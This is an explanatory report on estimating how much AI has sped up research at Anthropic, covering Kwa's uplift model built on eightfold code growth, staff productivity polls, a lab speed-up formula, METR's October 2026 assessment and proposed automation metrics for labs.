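In a note for METR, Kwa tried to work out researcher uplift from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. He divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else. He assumes that coding took half of the time before AI, that AI speeds up nothing but coding, and that people divide their time in the way that produces the most research. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two kinds of work is 1, the result is

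researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time once spent coding).

With eight times the code and a share of one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The share of one half is a guess, roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and the estimated uplift depends heavily on it. The uplift is 1.9 with a share of 30% and 4.3 with a share of 70%. It is below 2 if coding took less than a third of researchers' time.

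The answer depends much less on σ, as long as code output really rose eightfold. Kwa calculated what each value of σ would imply.

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

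When σ is low, researchers who can code faster spend less time coding and more on whatever is now scarce. They would produce eight times as much code only if coding became enormously faster, which would free nearly all their coding time for other work. When σ is high, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code. The two effects nearly cancel out when code output rises about eightfold, which Kwa calls a mathematical coincidence.

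Kwa also uses the table to put a lower limit on σ. He thinks AI has probably sped up coding by a factor of less than 23 and that people at Anthropic still spend more than 17% of their time on it, so σ should be at least 0.5. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's estimate for the steps from code to software releases was 0.25. At that value, Kwa's model would require AI to have sped up coding by a factor of about 270. Either coding and other research work can replace each other more easily than the steps of software production can, or much of Anthropic's extra code is worth little.

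Several of Kwa's checks bear on that second possibility. In one, AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. If each kind took half of the coding time before AI, low-stakes code would now be 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, giving an uplift of about 2.5. Other plausible divisions of coding time give uplifts between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers' finished changes were 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If AI lengthened Anthropic's code by that central estimate, the company's output grew 4.4-fold after adjusting for length, instead of eightfold, and Kwa's estimate of uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. People may also write code they hardly need because it takes little effort or because they enjoy it. Kwa's examples from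 METR include a web page that maps how all the tasks in a project depend on each other.

Kwa doubts these problems would bring the uplift below 2. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models do not seem to write much wordier code, so longer code can account for little of the rise from 2.5 to 8 times. AI probably also helps with work other than coding. If it makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. His central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5.

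Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one number. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, useful output has grown only about 2.5-fold, and Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush is also more worried about who is counted in the average. Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who contributed any in the previous twelve months, so the figure can change when people start or stop coding.

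Even useful code may not lead to more discoveries. A commenter on Kwa's note said they were testing more product ideas, faster and at lower cost, but found good ones about as often as before. The eightfold figure alone cannot rule out the same result in research.

### Asking the staff

Surveys can cover all of a researcher's work, including the parts that leave no code behind. In Anthropic's March poll, 130 research staff compared their output with Claude Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI, and the median answer was four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it should have excluded jobs like the 800 fixes, which is an advantage over counting lines of code.

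The respondents still had to imagine doing their current work without AI, and people are bad at this. Developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. According to Kwa, respondents to METR's survey of a wider range of engineers and researchers put their uplift at around 2. METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a risk report, provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

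By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting much larger productivity gains in informal Slack polls. Those using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

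### From researcher uplift to lab speed-up

Kwa takes the next step with a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

lab speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both researchers and computing power doubles the speed of progress. The formula is a CES function with σ equal to 1. The next table keeps computing power fixed to isolate the effect of AI. Its last column uses the same weights with σ equal to 0.5.

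| Source of the estimate | Researcher uplift | Lab speed-up if σ = 1 | Lab speed-up if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush's example | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| METR's survey | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's March poll | 4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's October polls | 12 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

The choice of σ makes little difference for small uplifts, but a twelvefold uplift makes the lab either four times or only twice as fast, depending on σ. At a σ of 0.5, even infinitely productive researchers could make the lab only 2.2 times as fast.

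In the system card it published with its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI's effect was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than in research judgement. This is compatible with Kwa's result. At a σ of 1, his uplift of 2.83 gives a lab speed-up of 1.8, and a doubling would require an uplift of about 3.5. The fourfold uplift from the March poll would slightly more than double the lab's pace, so if the system card was right, either the staff overestimated their gains or a σ of 1 is too high.

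Labs also speed up by adding processors. Kwa estimates that computing power triples every year, which by itself would multiply research input by 1.6 (3^0.45). A lab can therefore improve its models much faster while AI accounts for only part of the speedup. In his example, a lab gets eight times the computing power over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Progress would be about five times as fast, but AI would have contributed only a doubling.

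The formula has no terms for data, evaluation or review, so delays in those stages could make the lab speed-up smaller than either column suggests.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve instead of how productive the staff are. METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, using interviews with staff and internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

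On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR used, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with considerable uncertainty.

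METR's estimate is the most direct measure of a lab speed-up so far, and it is higher than Anthropic's recent figures. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with non-public data and found that the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

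If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is far below the twelvefold uplift in the October polls, but the gap does not prove that the staff exaggerated. At a σ of 0.5, a twelvefold uplift would make the lab only 2.0 times as fast because processors would hold it back. The polls also asked about Anthropic's newest internal model, which could have helped with only the last part of the year's work.

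The index may also understate how much research has sped up. Scores rise both because labs train with more compute and because they find better methods. Suppose growth in training compute had accounted for half of the earlier progress and continued at the same pace. Progress from better methods would then have had to become 2.8 times as fast for total progress to become 1.9 times as fast.

METR gives reasons why the estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may have improved more than on others, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The index includes unreleased models, so it leaves out any delay between finishing a model and releasing it. This makes it a better measure of how fast Anthropic improves models for its own use than of how fast customers get them. It does include delays during training, such as Anthropic's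 month-long freeze in April on changes to its training environments. Despite these delays, the company nearly doubled its pace over the year.

METR also looked for obstacles and saw no evidence that limits in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and according to Infobae it has no confidence in the conclusion. A stage of the work can also slow a lab considerably without stopping progress. Staff told METR that AI still mainly assisted research rather than doing it fully autonomously, which suggests that human attention remains one of the limits.

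Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's analysis within weeks.

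### What labs could publish

Labs could publish a good deal without revealing their methods. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress and human oversight. The table lists those most relevant to a lab's speed.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Whether work has shifted from coding to checking or planning | Needs tracking software; privacy |
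| Computing power by activity | Whether AI agents are taking processors from experiments | Needs a system for classifying use |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Also rises when training runs get bigger |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | How fast methods improve | May require extra training runs |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | How much people still add | Expensive; results depend on the tasks and people chosen |
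| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Whether lighter review lets more faults through | Takes the most effort |

Time records would be especially useful because they could replace some of Kwa's assumptions. In his model, researchers now spend 17% of their time coding if σ is 0.5, 50% if it is 1 and 83% if it is 2. Anthropic could find out roughly which figure is right by recording how its researchers spend their time for a few weeks. Records from before AI would be harder to reconstruct, but they would show whether coding took half of researchers' time, as he assumes.

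He and colleagues could not determine whether automated review at the business software company catches as many faults as people do. Defect records would help answer this. A lab would have to track each change after merging it and record who or what had reviewed it. The comparison would be fair only if the changes carried similar risks, since people probably review the most dangerous ones most closely.

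Chan, Padarath and colleagues advise companies to begin with easier measures, such as staff surveys, the number of researchers and the distribution of computing power. They suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals, and that independent groups estimate headcounts and compute use from public sources. Anthropic's September figures already include some of this information, such as the share of its research compute that went to safety work, which Raj gives as about 6% in one week of July.

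*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the problem of how to act on such measures, since the proposal sets no level above which automation is excessive. It is hard to choose a threshold without knowing how each measure relates to risk. For example, if a lab's AI led half of its research, the danger would depend on how well people could still check the results.

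None of the 14 measures tracks how long work waits between stages. Labs could calculate this from records their software probably already keeps, such as the times when an engineer submitted a change and someone approved it, or when a job joined the cluster's queue and started running. At the business software company, records of this kind showed the pressure on reviewers at the peak in 2025. An AI lab could publish the same figures for code review, processors, data requests and safety tests. Growing waits at one stage would point to the binding constraint, unless researchers had already learned to hold back work they knew would have to wait.
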